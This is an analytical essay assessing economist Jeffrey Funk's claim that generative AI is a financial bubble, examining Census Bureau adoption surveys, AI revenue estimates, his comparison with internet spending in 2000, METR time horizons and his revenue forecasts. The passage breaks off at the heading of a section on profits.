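# Jeffrey Funk on AI adoption, AI revenue and Big Tech's data-center spending

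## Who Jeffrey Funk is and what he argues

Jeffrey Funk is a technology consultant and retired professor who argues that generative AI, software that produces text, images and computer code, is the biggest financial bubble in history. Technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers, the large computer facilities that AI runs on. Funk says customers use AI too little, and pay too little for it, for the companies to earn that money back. He often writes with Gary Smith, an economics professor at Pomona College, and the two have warned of an AI bubble since February 2023.

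Funk is an engineer with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, and he has worked in universities and industry in the United States, Singapore and Japan, according to El Podcast's *Tech Bubble About to Burst*. His sixth book, *Unicorns, Hype and Bubbles*, came out in October 2024. A unicorn is a startup that investors value at $1 billion or more before it sells shares to the public. Funk criticized unicorns before he criticized AI. By his count, more than 85% of the unicorns that had gone public were still losing money in 2024. He is a fellow of the Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, whose website, Mind Matters, publishes his articles. The center is philosophically committed to "human exceptionalism", but Funk's case is financial and does not depend on it. He and Smith write columns for MarketWatch, a financial news site.

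His main pieces on the subject are these:

- October 2024, MarketWatch, with Smith: *The AI bubble is looking worse than the dot-com bubble*, a comparison of AI revenue with internet revenue in 2000.
- November 2024: Mind Matters' *AI Pessimists vs True Believers*, on the split among experts and the weakness of long-range forecasts.
- December 2024: Mind Matters' *AI Adoption is Slowing Amidst the "Biggest Gamble in Business History"*, which connects low use to low revenue and to share prices.
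- February 2025, MarketWatch, with Smith: *Big Tech's AI dream demands real money*, on companies that announce gains from AI without evidence.
- May 2025, MarketWatch: Funk and Smith (2025), in *You can see AI everywhere*, on missing profits and unreliable models.
- December 2025: Mind Matters' *The Generative AI Bubble Has Begun to Pop*, on losses and debt.
- February 2026, MarketWatch: Funk and Smith (2026), in *This year's Super Bowl ads*, on valuations without profits.
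- February 2026: Mind Matters' *AI Hype Explodes Again*, on a popular measure of AI progress.

In the December 2025 article, Funk sorted media talk about AI into "nirvana, doomsday and bubble". A month later, in Mind Matters' *Why isn't the AI bubble 'Common Knowledge' and Pop?* (2026), he put himself in the bubble camp, against those who expect rapid productivity gains and those who fear for humanity's survival. The camps overlap more than this division suggests, because AI could transform the economy, or endanger it, and still ruin investors who paid too much for AI shares. Funk and Smith list an Economist headline to that effect in their Super Bowl column.

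### From low use to a bubble

A few financial terms recur in Funk's argument. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on things it will use for years, here data centers and their chips. Hyperscalers, which do much of this spending, are companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon that run very large data centers and rent out computing. Revenue is what customers pay a company, and profit is what remains after costs, so a company can double its revenue and still lose more money than before. A run rate is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year, so $1 billion in May makes a run rate of $12 billion.

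Funk and Smith define a bubble strictly, as people buying an investment because they expect its price to rise, not because its cash flow justifies the price. A bubble can therefore form around a useful product. Smith's examples in Pomona College's *Economics Professor Gary Smith Warns About AI Bubble* include bicycles and radios, which he calls great inventions that set off bubbles in bicycle and radio stocks.

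Funk set out most of the argument in his December 2024 article. In full it runs as follows.

1. Few businesses use AI, and their workers use it lightly. This is a measurement, which Funk takes from surveys. The reading of it is his own: use once a week, he writes, "is nothing".
2. Customers therefore pay little for AI. This is partly measurement and partly estimate, because several of the largest companies publish no separate figure for AI revenue.
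3. Spending on data centers far exceeds what customers pay. Companies report their total capex, so the spending side is a measurement. The revenue that would justify it is a calculation, and the best-known result, the $600 billion a year of the venture capitalist David Cahn, depends on an assumed profit margin.
4. Investors have bid technology shares up to prices that only much larger profits could justify, and AI revenue will not produce those profits. The rise in prices is a fact. The absence of future profits is a forecast.
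5. AI shares are therefore in a bubble, and it will burst. This is a forecast too, and one without a date.

Funk's argument depends almost entirely on the lack of profits from AI. But low revenue in 2024 is of little use for predicting revenue in 2030 without knowing how fast it will grow. Funk responds with a rule he repeats in several articles, that a long-term forecast should be consistent with short-term trends. In late 2024 he could cite small software sales and surveys in which use by office workers had stalled as reasons to doubt that a boom was coming. The rule is sensible, but it also means he must revise his forecast when the short-term trend improves.

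The other part of Funk's case, which he has emphasized more since late 2025, is that AI companies charge users less than the service costs. In the January 2026 article, he explains that users pay AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay data-center owners for computing, and the owners buy chips from Nvidia and its competitors. Investors make up the AI companies' shortfall. Some of those investors are also suppliers, which Funk calls circular financing. For example, Nvidia invests in OpenAI, which spends the money on Nvidia's chips. On this account, Nvidia's large profits are not evidence of real demand. Even the small sums that users pay overstate demand, because fewer people would buy if prices covered the full cost.

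Optimists reply that Amazon also lost money for years. Funk responds that Amazon's losses were much smaller. Amazon had lost about $3 billion in total when it became profitable in its tenth year, whereas analysts who worked from Microsoft's accounts put OpenAI's loss at $11.5 billion in the third quarter of 2025 alone. That is a fair answer to the Amazon comparison, but it does not establish the Super Bowl column's stronger claim that the AI companies lose more money the more customers they have. A total loss includes the cost of developing new models, which does not depend on the number of customers. To show that each extra customer adds to the loss, Funk and Smith would need the cost of serving that customer, which they do not give.

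To explain why the bubble has not burst, Funk borrows the psychologist Steven Pinker's idea that people act together when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it too. Investors once shared the belief that a company must make profits, but Funk thinks they no longer do. He cites the share of startups that were profitable when they went public, which fell from 80% in the 1980s to under 20% in the 2010s. In his account, user numbers and the promise of human-level AI have taken the place of profit. He may be right, but this explanation makes his bubble theory hard to test, because a rising market fits it as well as a falling one.

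### Why he expects demand to stay low

Funk forecasts weak revenue because of what he thinks language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its competitors, can do. In their May 2025 column, Funk and Smith accept that the models are useful for simple factual questions, first drafts and code for well-defined problems. A person can check the results, and none of these uses is tremendously profitable. The bigger profits would come from work such as medical advice and legal argument, where mistakes are expensive and, they say, nobody can trust the models to be right.

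Suppose, for example, that a right answer is worth $100 to a business and an unnoticed wrong one costs it $10,000. The business then profits from using unchecked answers only if fewer than about one in a hundred is wrong. If an expert checks every answer, the business saves only the difference between the cost of checking the work and the cost of doing it.

Smith thinks more training will not remove the fault, because it lies in how the models work. He compares them to Nigel Richards, who won French-language Scrabble championships without knowing what the words meant. Smith argues that a model that does not understand its own text cannot tell truth from falsehood. In November 2024 Funk cited two research papers as further evidence. In one, published in Nature, researchers found that larger models may have become less reliable. In the other, six Apple researchers concluded that the models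 of the day were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

Those findings concern models from 2024, and a buyer compares AI with the person who would otherwise do the job, not with perfection. Funk dismissed an early report that AI made better diagnoses than doctors because the study had a sample of six. Microsoft AI has since reported, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), that its system was right in 80% of fairly typical simulated emergency cases, against 47% for generalist physicians. Both would fail any strict test of reliability, but the system made fewer errors.

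Funk also gives a reason unrelated to accuracy. In December 2024 he argued that costs fall only when a company redesigns the way it works, which takes cooperation between managers and staff, many of whom were using AI in secret. In June 2026 he wrote in Mind Matters' *AI and the extraordinary claims made without extraordinary evidence* (2026) that automation needs more human labor than executives notice, such as the people who stand by to take over a self-driving car when it gets into trouble. He cited a survey in which more than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while two-thirds of staff without management duties said it saved them less than two hours or nothing. This is a good argument that demand will grow slowly, but it supports the claim of a bubble only if we also assume that investors will not wait.

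### The objection to METR's measure

In February 2026 Funk applied the reliability argument to one of the most quoted measures of AI progress, the time horizon estimated by METR, a research organization that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need to do it, at which the model succeeds half the time. A widely read post on X, "Something Big Is Happening", reported that the horizon had reached nearly five hours with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and was doubling about every seven months. In Mind Matters Funk objected that the post did not mention the 50% success rate, which he called "unacceptable for almost every job in the world".

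He is right about the omission, and it matters because most readers will take "can complete" to mean "can be relied on to complete". He then asked why METR or somebody else does not publish figures for 99%. METR publishes horizons at 80% success as well as 50%, and Funk had mentioned both a month earlier. A figure for 99% would be hard to obtain because if one test task in a hundred had a faulty answer key, errors in the test would be as common as the AI failures it was meant to count.

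Funk then calculated that a model that fails half the time would need ten years to reach 99.95% success if its failures halved every year. The arithmetic is correct, since 50% halved ten times is 0.049%. But 99.95% is a much stricter standard than the 99% he had just asked about, which the same model would reach in under six years. Funk added that errors will not halve every year.

A more basic problem with the calculation is that it treats 50% as the model's success rate. METR fixes the rate at 50% and finds the task length at which the model achieves it. A model that succeeds half the time on five-hour tasks does better on ten-minute ones, and as its horizon lengthens, its success rate on any particular task tends to rise.

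OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of how fast agents are improving. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The failure rate therefore fell from 77% to 54% in seven months, and at that pace it would fall by about 46% in a year. That is close to the halving that Funk ruled out, though seven months is a short period and the last few percent of failures may well be the hardest to eliminate. The strongest models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they still fail at many shorter tasks, as OpenAI's figures show.

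Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how long the results take to check. If a task takes five hours by hand and a person can check the model's result in half an hour, then trying the model first, and doing the work by hand when it fails, takes three hours on average. Programmers can often check results quickly by running the code, but a lawyer who must reread every case to verify a brief can't.

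### His answer to the revenue growth of 2026

The short-term trend did turn up. The technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate had climbed from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $30 billion in April 2026 and then past $47 billion. He first observed of this growth that agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests programs largely by itself, "really works". In late 2024 Funk had described AI's role in coding as mostly autocomplete.

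Funk kept his forecast. In May 2026, he disputed AI startups' revenue figures in *AI Startups are Measuring their Revenues in Likely Fraudulent Ways*, published by Mind Matters. He focused on annual recurring revenue (ARR), which he describes as one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. He argued that any single month can mislead because startups run constant promotions. A company may, he said, count a free three-month trial as revenue although the customer will cancel before paying, or book payments for a feature it has yet to build. He also pointed to joint ventures in which OpenAI puts in about $1.5 billion and private-equity firms have the companies they own buy OpenAI's software. The Wall Street Journal had asked whether such deals amount to paying partners to use the product.

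Some of this is sound. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* (2026) also warns that run rates can mislead. They also aren't comparable between companies. According to Evans, Anthropic reports its figure before subtracting payments to the partners that run its models, and OpenAI reports its figure after subtracting them. Fraud is a much more serious accusation, and Funk supports it mainly with a list of founders convicted in unrelated cases. Evans told people who thought the revenue was invented that inventing it would be securities fraud, and that audited accounts would soon show whether it was real.

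Anthropic's securities filing of November 2026 largely supports its earlier run rate. Fortune, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, about 47% more than in the previous one. That implies roughly $11.6 billion for April to June, or $46 billion a year, which almost exactly matches the run rate. The filing doesn't cover OpenAI's sales.

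The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* says that Ed Zitron, whom Funk cites on OpenAI's losses, has also turned to alleging fraud. The article argues that alleging fraud is the only option left once the claim that companies do not use AI has failed, whereas a case for a bubble must depend on revenue projections. That is a fair warning to Funk too, though he can also argue from AI companies' losses. He was careless about those losses in June 2026, when he relayed a claim that OpenAI loses $1.69 for every dollar of revenue and that Anthropic's losses are similar. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was $567 million, or about three cents per dollar of revenue. Its net loss was far larger, $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.

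The June article also reported that companies had begun to ration AI. Some employees had been using as much computing as they could to look modern, and Meta's chief technology officer told staff that "nobody should be using AI tools just for the sake of using them". Funk asked whether the bubble would now pop or whether this was "another false alarm". Anthropic's growth slowed over the following quarter, from about 144% to 47%.

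## What the Census Bureau figures show about business use of AI

Funk's claim that few businesses use AI comes mostly from one survey, the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), whose results he has taken from The Economist. The bureau sends out this short questionnaire every two weeks. It asks businesses about topics such as revenue, hiring and prices, and since September 2023 it has also asked about AI. The survey is the best source for the share of American businesses that use AI, but it doesn't measure what they spend on it.

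### How the survey works

Every year the Bureau draws a sample of about 1.2 million businesses and splits it into six panels of about 200,000, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026). The panels take turns getting the questionnaire, one every two weeks, so each business gets it every 12 weeks. The sample covers businesses with employees, except farms. Businesses don't have to answer, and most don't. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put the response rate at around 10% from November 2025 to February 2026, when the survey carried extra questions on AI. About 117,000 businesses responded in that time.

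To correct for missing answers, the Bureau gives more weight to respondents from the states, industries and size groups where few businesses replied. This helps if restaurants ignore the survey more often than law firms do, but not if restaurants that use AI are more likely to fill in an online form than similar restaurants that don't.

Until the autumn of 2025, the survey asked whether the business had used AI "in producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. A yes counts the same whether one employee used AI once or the whole company depends on it. The Bureau kept the question narrow because it wanted to capture significant use, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note that compares three surveys. For example, a furniture maker that used AI only to write its advertisements should have answered no.

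### The figures since 2023

Tabarrok (2026) reports in *AI and Employment* that 3.7% of businesses answered yes to this narrow question in September 2023. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a policy research organization, gives figures of 4.6% for the beginning of 2024 and 10% for September 2025.

A government shutdown then interrupted the survey. When collection resumed on November 17, 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in any of its business functions", and 17.3% said yes. Nearly all of the jump must come from the wording, because the old measure had risen only six points in two years. The proportional jump was largest in industries where AI is more common in the office than on the production line. Allen found that the reported rate rose by 159% in manufacturing and by 47% in professional services, which include law and accounting.

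The broader measure stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*. It has risen faster since, reaching 24.6% for the two weeks to October 4, 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's tabulation of the Census releases.

The Bureau changed the wording again. Since October 19, 2026, the questionnaire has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, traces the change to an executive order. The new wording seems to have made little difference so far.

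| Two weeks asked about | Wording | Businesses that said yes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| To November 16, 2025 | AI in any business function | 17.3% |
| To April 19, 2026 | AI in any business function | 19.8% |
| To October 4, 2026 | AI in any business function | 24.6% |
| To October 18, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 24.2% |
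| To November 1, 2026 | "Super Intelligence" in any business function | 25.0% |

Comparing 3.7% directly with 25% exaggerates the growth in AI use because the wording of the survey question changed. From November 2025 to October 2026, when the wording stayed the same, the share of businesses reporting AI use grew by about 42%. Only a quarter of businesses now report any use in a two-week period, so Funk is still right that most do not.

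### Where Funk's 5% and 11% come from

In his December 2024 article for Mind Matters, Funk quoted The Economist as saying that only 5% of American businesses were using AI "in their products and services". The Census Bureau had asked about using AI to produce goods or services, which includes uses that put no AI in the product, such as a bakery planning its baking with AI. The Economist's *Why your company is struggling to scale up generative AI*, from November 2024, gave the same 5%, named the Bureau as the source, and nearly matched its wording ("to produce goods or services"). The 5% figure was roughly right, if a little low, since Allen's growth figures imply a rate of about 5.7% in September 2024.

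In December 2025, Funk wrote in Mind Matters that AI adoption at work had fallen to 11% of Americans, "according to Census Bureau data". This second figure has a bigger problem than his first, because the Bureau had not published it. It comes from The Economist's *Investors bet on AI boom even as business adoption but workplace usage* (November 26, 2025), which introduced it with "we estimate" and described it as employment-weighted. Funk left out both qualifications. Conversable Economist's *How Much Are US Firms Using AI Tools* (2025) gives the article's original headline as "Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening".

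A firm-weighted rate is the share of businesses that use AI. An employment-weighted rate weights each business by its number of workers. Suppose 4 of 95 firms with 5 workers each use AI, and so does 1 of 5 firms with 1,000 workers each. Five firms in 100 use AI, so the firm-weighted rate is 5%. Those five firms employ 1,020 of the 5,475 workers, so the employment-weighted rate is about 19%. All 1,000 of the large firm's workers count towards that 19%, even if only ten of them have ever tried AI, so it isn't the share of workers who use AI. Readers could easily misread The Economist's phrase, "the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work", that way, and they are almost certain to misread Funk's shorter version.

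The 11% estimate is easy to reproduce. By Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more workers employ about 56% of the workforce. If about 12% of those firms and 10% of the rest said yes, the weighted average is 11%. The estimate is reasonable for the question the Bureau was then asking, but it was already old. The shutdown had delayed the last results on the narrow question from October 9 to November 20, so the figure Funk gave for "now" described September. On the broader question, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the employment-weighted rate at 32% for November 2025 to January 2026, compared with 18% of firms.

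The narrow question also misses workers' secret use of AI, which Funk had stressed. Bonney and colleagues found that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, more than the 18% that reported using it in a business function. If much of the use is secret, a survey of businesses will undercount it.

### Was adoption slowing?

The headline of Funk's December 2024 article said that AI adoption was slowing. His evidence was a survey of 17,372 desk workers in 15 countries, published by Slack, which makes workplace messaging software, as *The Fall 2024 Workforce Index Shows Executives and Employees Investing in AI* (2024). The share of desk workers who had tried AI grew from 20% to 32% worldwide between September 2023 and March 2024. By August, the share had risen only from 32% to 33% in the United States and by two percentage points in France. The share of workers excited about AI had dropped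 from 47% to 41%.

Funk reported these numbers correctly, and Slack itself wrote of "signs of cooling". But a pause of a few months is weak evidence of a trend, and the Census figures show that adoption sped up in the months after Funk said it was slowing. Allen calculates that the share of businesses using AI grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, after growing by about two points the year before.

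There was already some sign of this when Funk wrote. Businesses in the survey also report whether they expect to use AI within six months, and Goldschlag points out that the share expecting to do so began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still following its earlier trend. Actual use picked up at the start of 2025. But these expectations are an imperfect guide. In late 2023, 6.5% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services*, but the share actually using it was still below 6% the following September.

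Growth slowed in the second quarter of 2025, as Allen notes. The adoption rate fell among large firms, and the investment firm Apollo Global Management drew attention to the fall with a chart that September. Willison rebuilt the chart from the Census files and found that the rate for firms with 250 or more workers peaked at around 14% in July and reached a low of 12% in August. Funk, following The Economist almost word for word, wrote that adoption had "fallen sharply" at these firms.

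Two points out of 14 is a noticeable drop, but few large firms answer the survey. Allen's figures imply about 440 in each two-week round. In a simple random sample of that size, a rate of 13% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so two rounds could easily differ by two points when nothing had changed. Apollo averaged six rounds, which lowers the standard error to about 0.7 points and makes chance a less convincing explanation. A change in the sample could also explain the drop. The Bureau replaced its entire sample on July 14, 2025, so answers from a new set of firms were entering the average just as it fell, and firms may answer differently the first time they get the questionnaire.

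The Census Bureau stopped asking the narrow question too soon to settle whether large firms retreated from AI in the summer of 2025. On the broader question, the six-round average share of large firms reporting AI use rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October, so any retreat was brief.

In December 2025, Funk also cited as evidence of stagnation a survey in which use at work fell from 46% in June to 37% in September. This too came from The Economist, which credited it to Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues. Another survey of individuals, the Real-Time Population Survey, shows growth. Allen reports that the share of workers using generative AI for their jobs grew from about 31% to 41% in the year to November 2025, and that growth in the last quarter of that year was the fastest since the survey began covering generative AI in 2024. The Economist had used the same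 survey to argue that daily use was flat, at 12.1% of working-age adults in August 2024 and 12.6% a year later. Allen compared one November with the next and found that daily use rose by about a third. These series fluctuate so much that the choice of starting month can determine whether adoption looks stagnant or fast.

### Why other surveys give 41% and 78%

At the end of 2025 an American could read that 18%, 41% or 78% was the rate of AI adoption. Allen sets the three figures side by side:

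- The 18% is the share of businesses that use AI, from the BTOS.
- The 41% is the share of workers who use generative AI for their jobs, from the Real-Time Population Survey, which gets 5,000 to 6,000 responses.
- The 78% is the share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI, from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questioned 1,032 executives.

Allen thinks the survey results differ mainly because some surveys count firms and others count workers. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 workers, but they employ only 27% of the workforce. A survey of firms therefore covers mostly small ones, while a survey of workers includes many people at large companies, which use AI more. The economist John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, makes a similar point in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). He says the figure of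 nearly 80% contributed to a sense that AI was arriving very rapidly, although it was weighted by employment.

Weighting explains less of the gap than this suggests, because the Atlanta survey's rate would still be 69% without it, and the Census rate is only 32% with it. Most of the difference must have other causes. The Atlanta survey has a much larger proportion of big firms. It also gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and image processing, and a firm counts if it uses any one of them. The rate falls to 54% when only text generation with language models counts. Allen adds that executives may feel pressure to say that their firms use AI. It is reasonable to think that the BTOS is too strict, but also that 78% is too high. Allen himself treats 78% as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

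### Light use and heavy spending

Funk's answer to the higher figures is that weekly use "is nothing". He added that even daily use was not a big deal, and that he wanted to know how many workers used AI every hour, as they use computers.

For most users, the evidence supports Funk. In the Real-Time Population Survey of November 2025, 35% of workers had used generative AI in the past week, but only 12% had used it every day. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Tabarrok reports that 64% of the American businesses that use AI told the Census Bureau they had changed nothing about the business to use it.

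But Funk wants to infer from light use that customers pay little, which requires knowing how spending is distributed. In the example of the 100 firms, suppose the 20 workers at the small firms that use AI each have a $20 monthly subscription, as do ten people at the large firm. Total spending is $600 a month. If the large firm instead has 100 programmers who each run up $1,000 a month in computing charges, total spending is $100,400 a month, but the adoption rates are still 5% and 19%.

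Hours at the keyboard are a poor guide for the same reason. A computer does little when nobody is using it, but a coding agent can work through a long task after a single instruction, while the customer pays for the computing. Allen writes that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, could be enough to justify the investment in AI, though he adds that research on this is still at an early stage.

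Events in early 2026 fit the idea. Anthropic's revenue run rate more than tripled between the end of 2025 and April 2026, largely because of coding, while the share of American businesses using AI rose from about 18% to 20%. Nobody could have predicted that revenue growth from the two-point rise in adoption. Only 13% of the businesses that use generative AI use it for coding, or roughly 3% of all businesses. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic also sells to individuals and to customers abroad.

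Funk could fairly argue that concentrated spending carries its own risk. When revenue depends on a small number of heavy users, rationing by a few large companies can hurt AI sales even while the Census figure keeps rising. Some large companies had begun to ration AI by June 2026.

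## How Funk estimates AI revenue and compares it with the internet in 2000

Funk's case depends less on how many businesses use AI than on how much customers pay for it. Between October 2024 and May 2025, he and Smith gave four totals for generative AI:

- October 2024: less than $10 billion, in the MarketWatch column on the dot-com bubble, which Mind Matters quoted at length.
- November 2024: about $17 billion a year, a figure from the data company PitchBook that Funk cited in Mind Matters.
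- February 2025: $10 billion to $30 billion.
- May 2025: $30 billion to $35 billion a year.

The last total is more than three times the first, mostly because they count different companies and products. Little of the difference is growth, since the first two totals came out weeks apart and the last is for 2024, so all four cover roughly the same period. The difference hardly affects the claim that revenue fell far short of spending, because $10 billion and $35 billion are both small fractions of the $600 billion a year that Cahn calculated. But anyone who read the totals as a series would think revenue had tripled in seven months, which would distort their forecasts.

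In the May 2025 total, Funk and Smith put OpenAI, Anthropic and other startups at under $5 billion combined, Microsoft at $10 billion to $13 billion, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, at about $10 billion. These add up to at most $28 billion, so at least a few billion must come from other companies.

The Microsoft figure has the best source. On its October 2024 earnings call, Microsoft told investors that its AI business would pass an annual run rate of $10 billion in the following quarter. A business that reaches that rate only in December has earned less than $10 billion over the year, so the figure overstates Microsoft's AI revenue for 2024.

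### Undisclosed figures and double counting

Outsiders have to estimate AI revenue because the big companies combine it with revenue from everything else they sell. When a business buys Microsoft's office software with an AI assistant included, it pays one bill, and somebody must decide how much of that is AI revenue. Microsoft used to publish how much AI added to the growth of Azure, its cloud computing service, but had stopped by October 2025, according to the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft (2025). Microsoft didn't report Azure's quarterly revenue until October 2026, when the figure was $33.2 billion, as Bishop (2026) reported in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*.

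Funk's method also counts some money twice. If a customer pays OpenAI $20 and OpenAI pays Microsoft $12 of it for computing, adding the two companies' revenue gives $32. If OpenAI also spends $10 of its investors' money on Microsoft's computers, the total rises to $42, although the customer has still paid only $20. End-user revenue, which is what final customers pay, is the total minus everything Microsoft receives from OpenAI.

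Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and OpenAI still owed it $6 billion at the end of that year, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*. Corden (2026), in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI*, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. If the share was the same in 2024, the May 2025 total is too high by $7 billion to $9 billion, or about a quarter. The mistake weakened Funk and Smith's case, because they were arguing that the total was small.

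The overlap has kept growing. Bishop (2026) reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's entire revenue for the same three months was also $10 billion.

### The comparison with 2000

In October 2024 Funk and Smith compared AI revenue with what people spent on the internet in 2000, at the peak of the dot-com bubble. They added up three kinds of spending.

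| Spending in 2000 | How they calculated it | In 2000 dollars | In 2024 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | 134 million at $5,101 each | $684 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Internet access | 361 million users at $113 a month | $489 billion | $850 billion |
| E-commerce | a total from a March 2001 article | $286 billion | $500 billion |
| Sum | | $1.46 trillion | $2.55 trillion |

Funk and Smith multiplied correctly but got the total wrong. They wrote that the internet generated "more than $1.5 trillion" in 2024 dollars, about $1 trillion less than the sum of their own figures. Most likely they added the amounts in 2000 dollars, rounded up, and labeled the result as 2024 dollars. Funk repeated the $1.5 trillion figure in November. In one column, he and Smith also gave computer sales as $1.2 billion, but must have meant $1.2 trillion.

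The two prices are a more serious problem because both are too high. In 2000, an ordinary desktop computer cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000, not $5,101. America Online, then the largest internet provider in the United States, charged $21.95 a month for unlimited access, about a fifth of $113. With computers at $1,500 and access at America Online's price, computer sales fall to about $200 billion and access revenue falls to about $95 billion. Even $95 billion is probably too high, because many of the 361 million users shared a connection at home or went online at work. With e-commerce unchanged, the corrected total is about $580 billion, or $1 trillion in 2024 dollars.

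That is still about 60 times PitchBook's $17 billion for AI, so the wrong prices don't overturn the comparison. The items included in the comparison are a bigger weakness.

Funk and Smith count all computer sales in 2000 toward the internet, though people also bought computers to write letters, keep accounts and play games. AI users mostly don't need a new device, since ChatGPT runs on the phone or laptop they already have, so their low spending on hardware doesn't show that they value AI less. E-commerce is even less comparable, because when somebody paid $30 for a book online, most of the money went to the publisher, the printer and the delivery company, and the customer would probably have bought the book in a shop otherwise. The equivalent for AI would be the full price of everything people buy with a chatbot's help, which Funk and Smith leave out.

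Internet access is the closest match to an AI subscription. At America Online's price, internet access revenue in 2000 was about $165 billion in 2024 dollars, roughly ten times PitchBook's figure for AI and five times Funk and Smith's highest total.

Funk's comparison also matches the second year of the generative AI business with the seventh year of the web. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years before the end of 2024, while the first popular web browser appeared in 1993. At the end of 1995, the web's second full year, the internet had about 16 million users. At $21.95 a month, they would have paid about $4 billion a year, or $7 billion in 2024 dollars, which is less than customers paid for AI in 2024. The comparison with 2000 is therefore too harsh on AI, although comparing second years is too generous, because OpenAI could sell to billions of people who were already online,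 while early internet providers had to wait for customers to buy computers and modems.

Even with perfect figures, the comparison might not show which bubble is bigger. Funk and Smith reason that if the internet bubble burst despite so much revenue, AI must be in a worse position with far less. But most of the money in their internet total went to computer makers, telephone companies and ordinary sellers of goods, and little went to the startups that collapsed. Comparing the bubbles would require dividing the value of the companies in each by those companies' revenue or profit, which Funk and Smith didn't do.

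### The 35% forecast

Funk assumes in his forecast that AI revenue grows by 35% a year. Starting from $35 billion in 2024, revenue would reach about $64 billion in 2026, $116 billion in 2028 and $212 billion in 2030.

Anthropic and OpenAI alone are on course to exceed Funk's 2026 revenue figure of $64 billion for the whole industry. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year was $33.2 billion. OpenAI's was $6.7 billion in the second quarter and $10 billion in the third, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The article also reports 18% growth in the second quarter, which implies revenue of about $5.7 billion in the first. Together the two companies earned about $56 billion by the end of September. If neither grows in the fourth quarter, they will finish the year at about $83 billion.

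Current run rates are well ahead of the forecast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue amounts to $68 billion a year, and OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September. In April 2026 Microsoft put its AI run rate at $37 billion, up 123% in a year. If about 70% of that came from OpenAI, Microsoft's other AI revenue was roughly $11 billion a year. The three companies' combined run rate is then about $129 billion, more than the forecast gives for 2028. It would need to grow only 13% a year to reach $212 billion in 2030. It is also about 78% of the $165 billion that internet access brought in during 2000 at the corrected price.

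These sums combine Anthropic's revenue before its partners take their share with OpenAI's revenue after its partners take theirs. Anthropic's method is the right one for measuring end-user revenue, and OpenAI's method makes the total slightly too low.

The forecast was too low given the trend at the time. The research group Epoch AI fitted growth curves to each company's revenue after it first reached a $1 billion run rate. OpenAI's revenue had grown about 3.4 times a year and Anthropic's about ten times, whereas 35% growth is 1.35 times a year. OpenAI's revenue followed its curve closely throughout, so it was already growing at about that pace in May 2025. Funk's rule that long-term forecasts should agree with short-term trends would have led him to a much higher number. Epoch AI warned that growth this fast often slows as companies get bigger.

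Anthropic's revenue growth has now slowed. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) reported that the company added $6.8 billion in revenue in the second quarter but only $5.2 billion in the third, according to early figures, and that its monthly revenue barely rose between July and September. In *Anthropic业绩“好但不够好”*, 赵 cites an estimate that monthly growth fell from about 33% to between 3.4% and 6.6%. Even 3.4% a month compounds to 49% a year, still faster than Funk's forecast.

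OpenAI's recent figures are better evidence for Funk. In October it told investors that its revenue run rate was $50 billion, not the $70 billion it had previously indicated, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026). EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) that the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November. Funk's forecast was too low by half, but two flat months are a good reason not to assume that the growth of early 2026 will continue until 2030.

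### Profits instead of revenue

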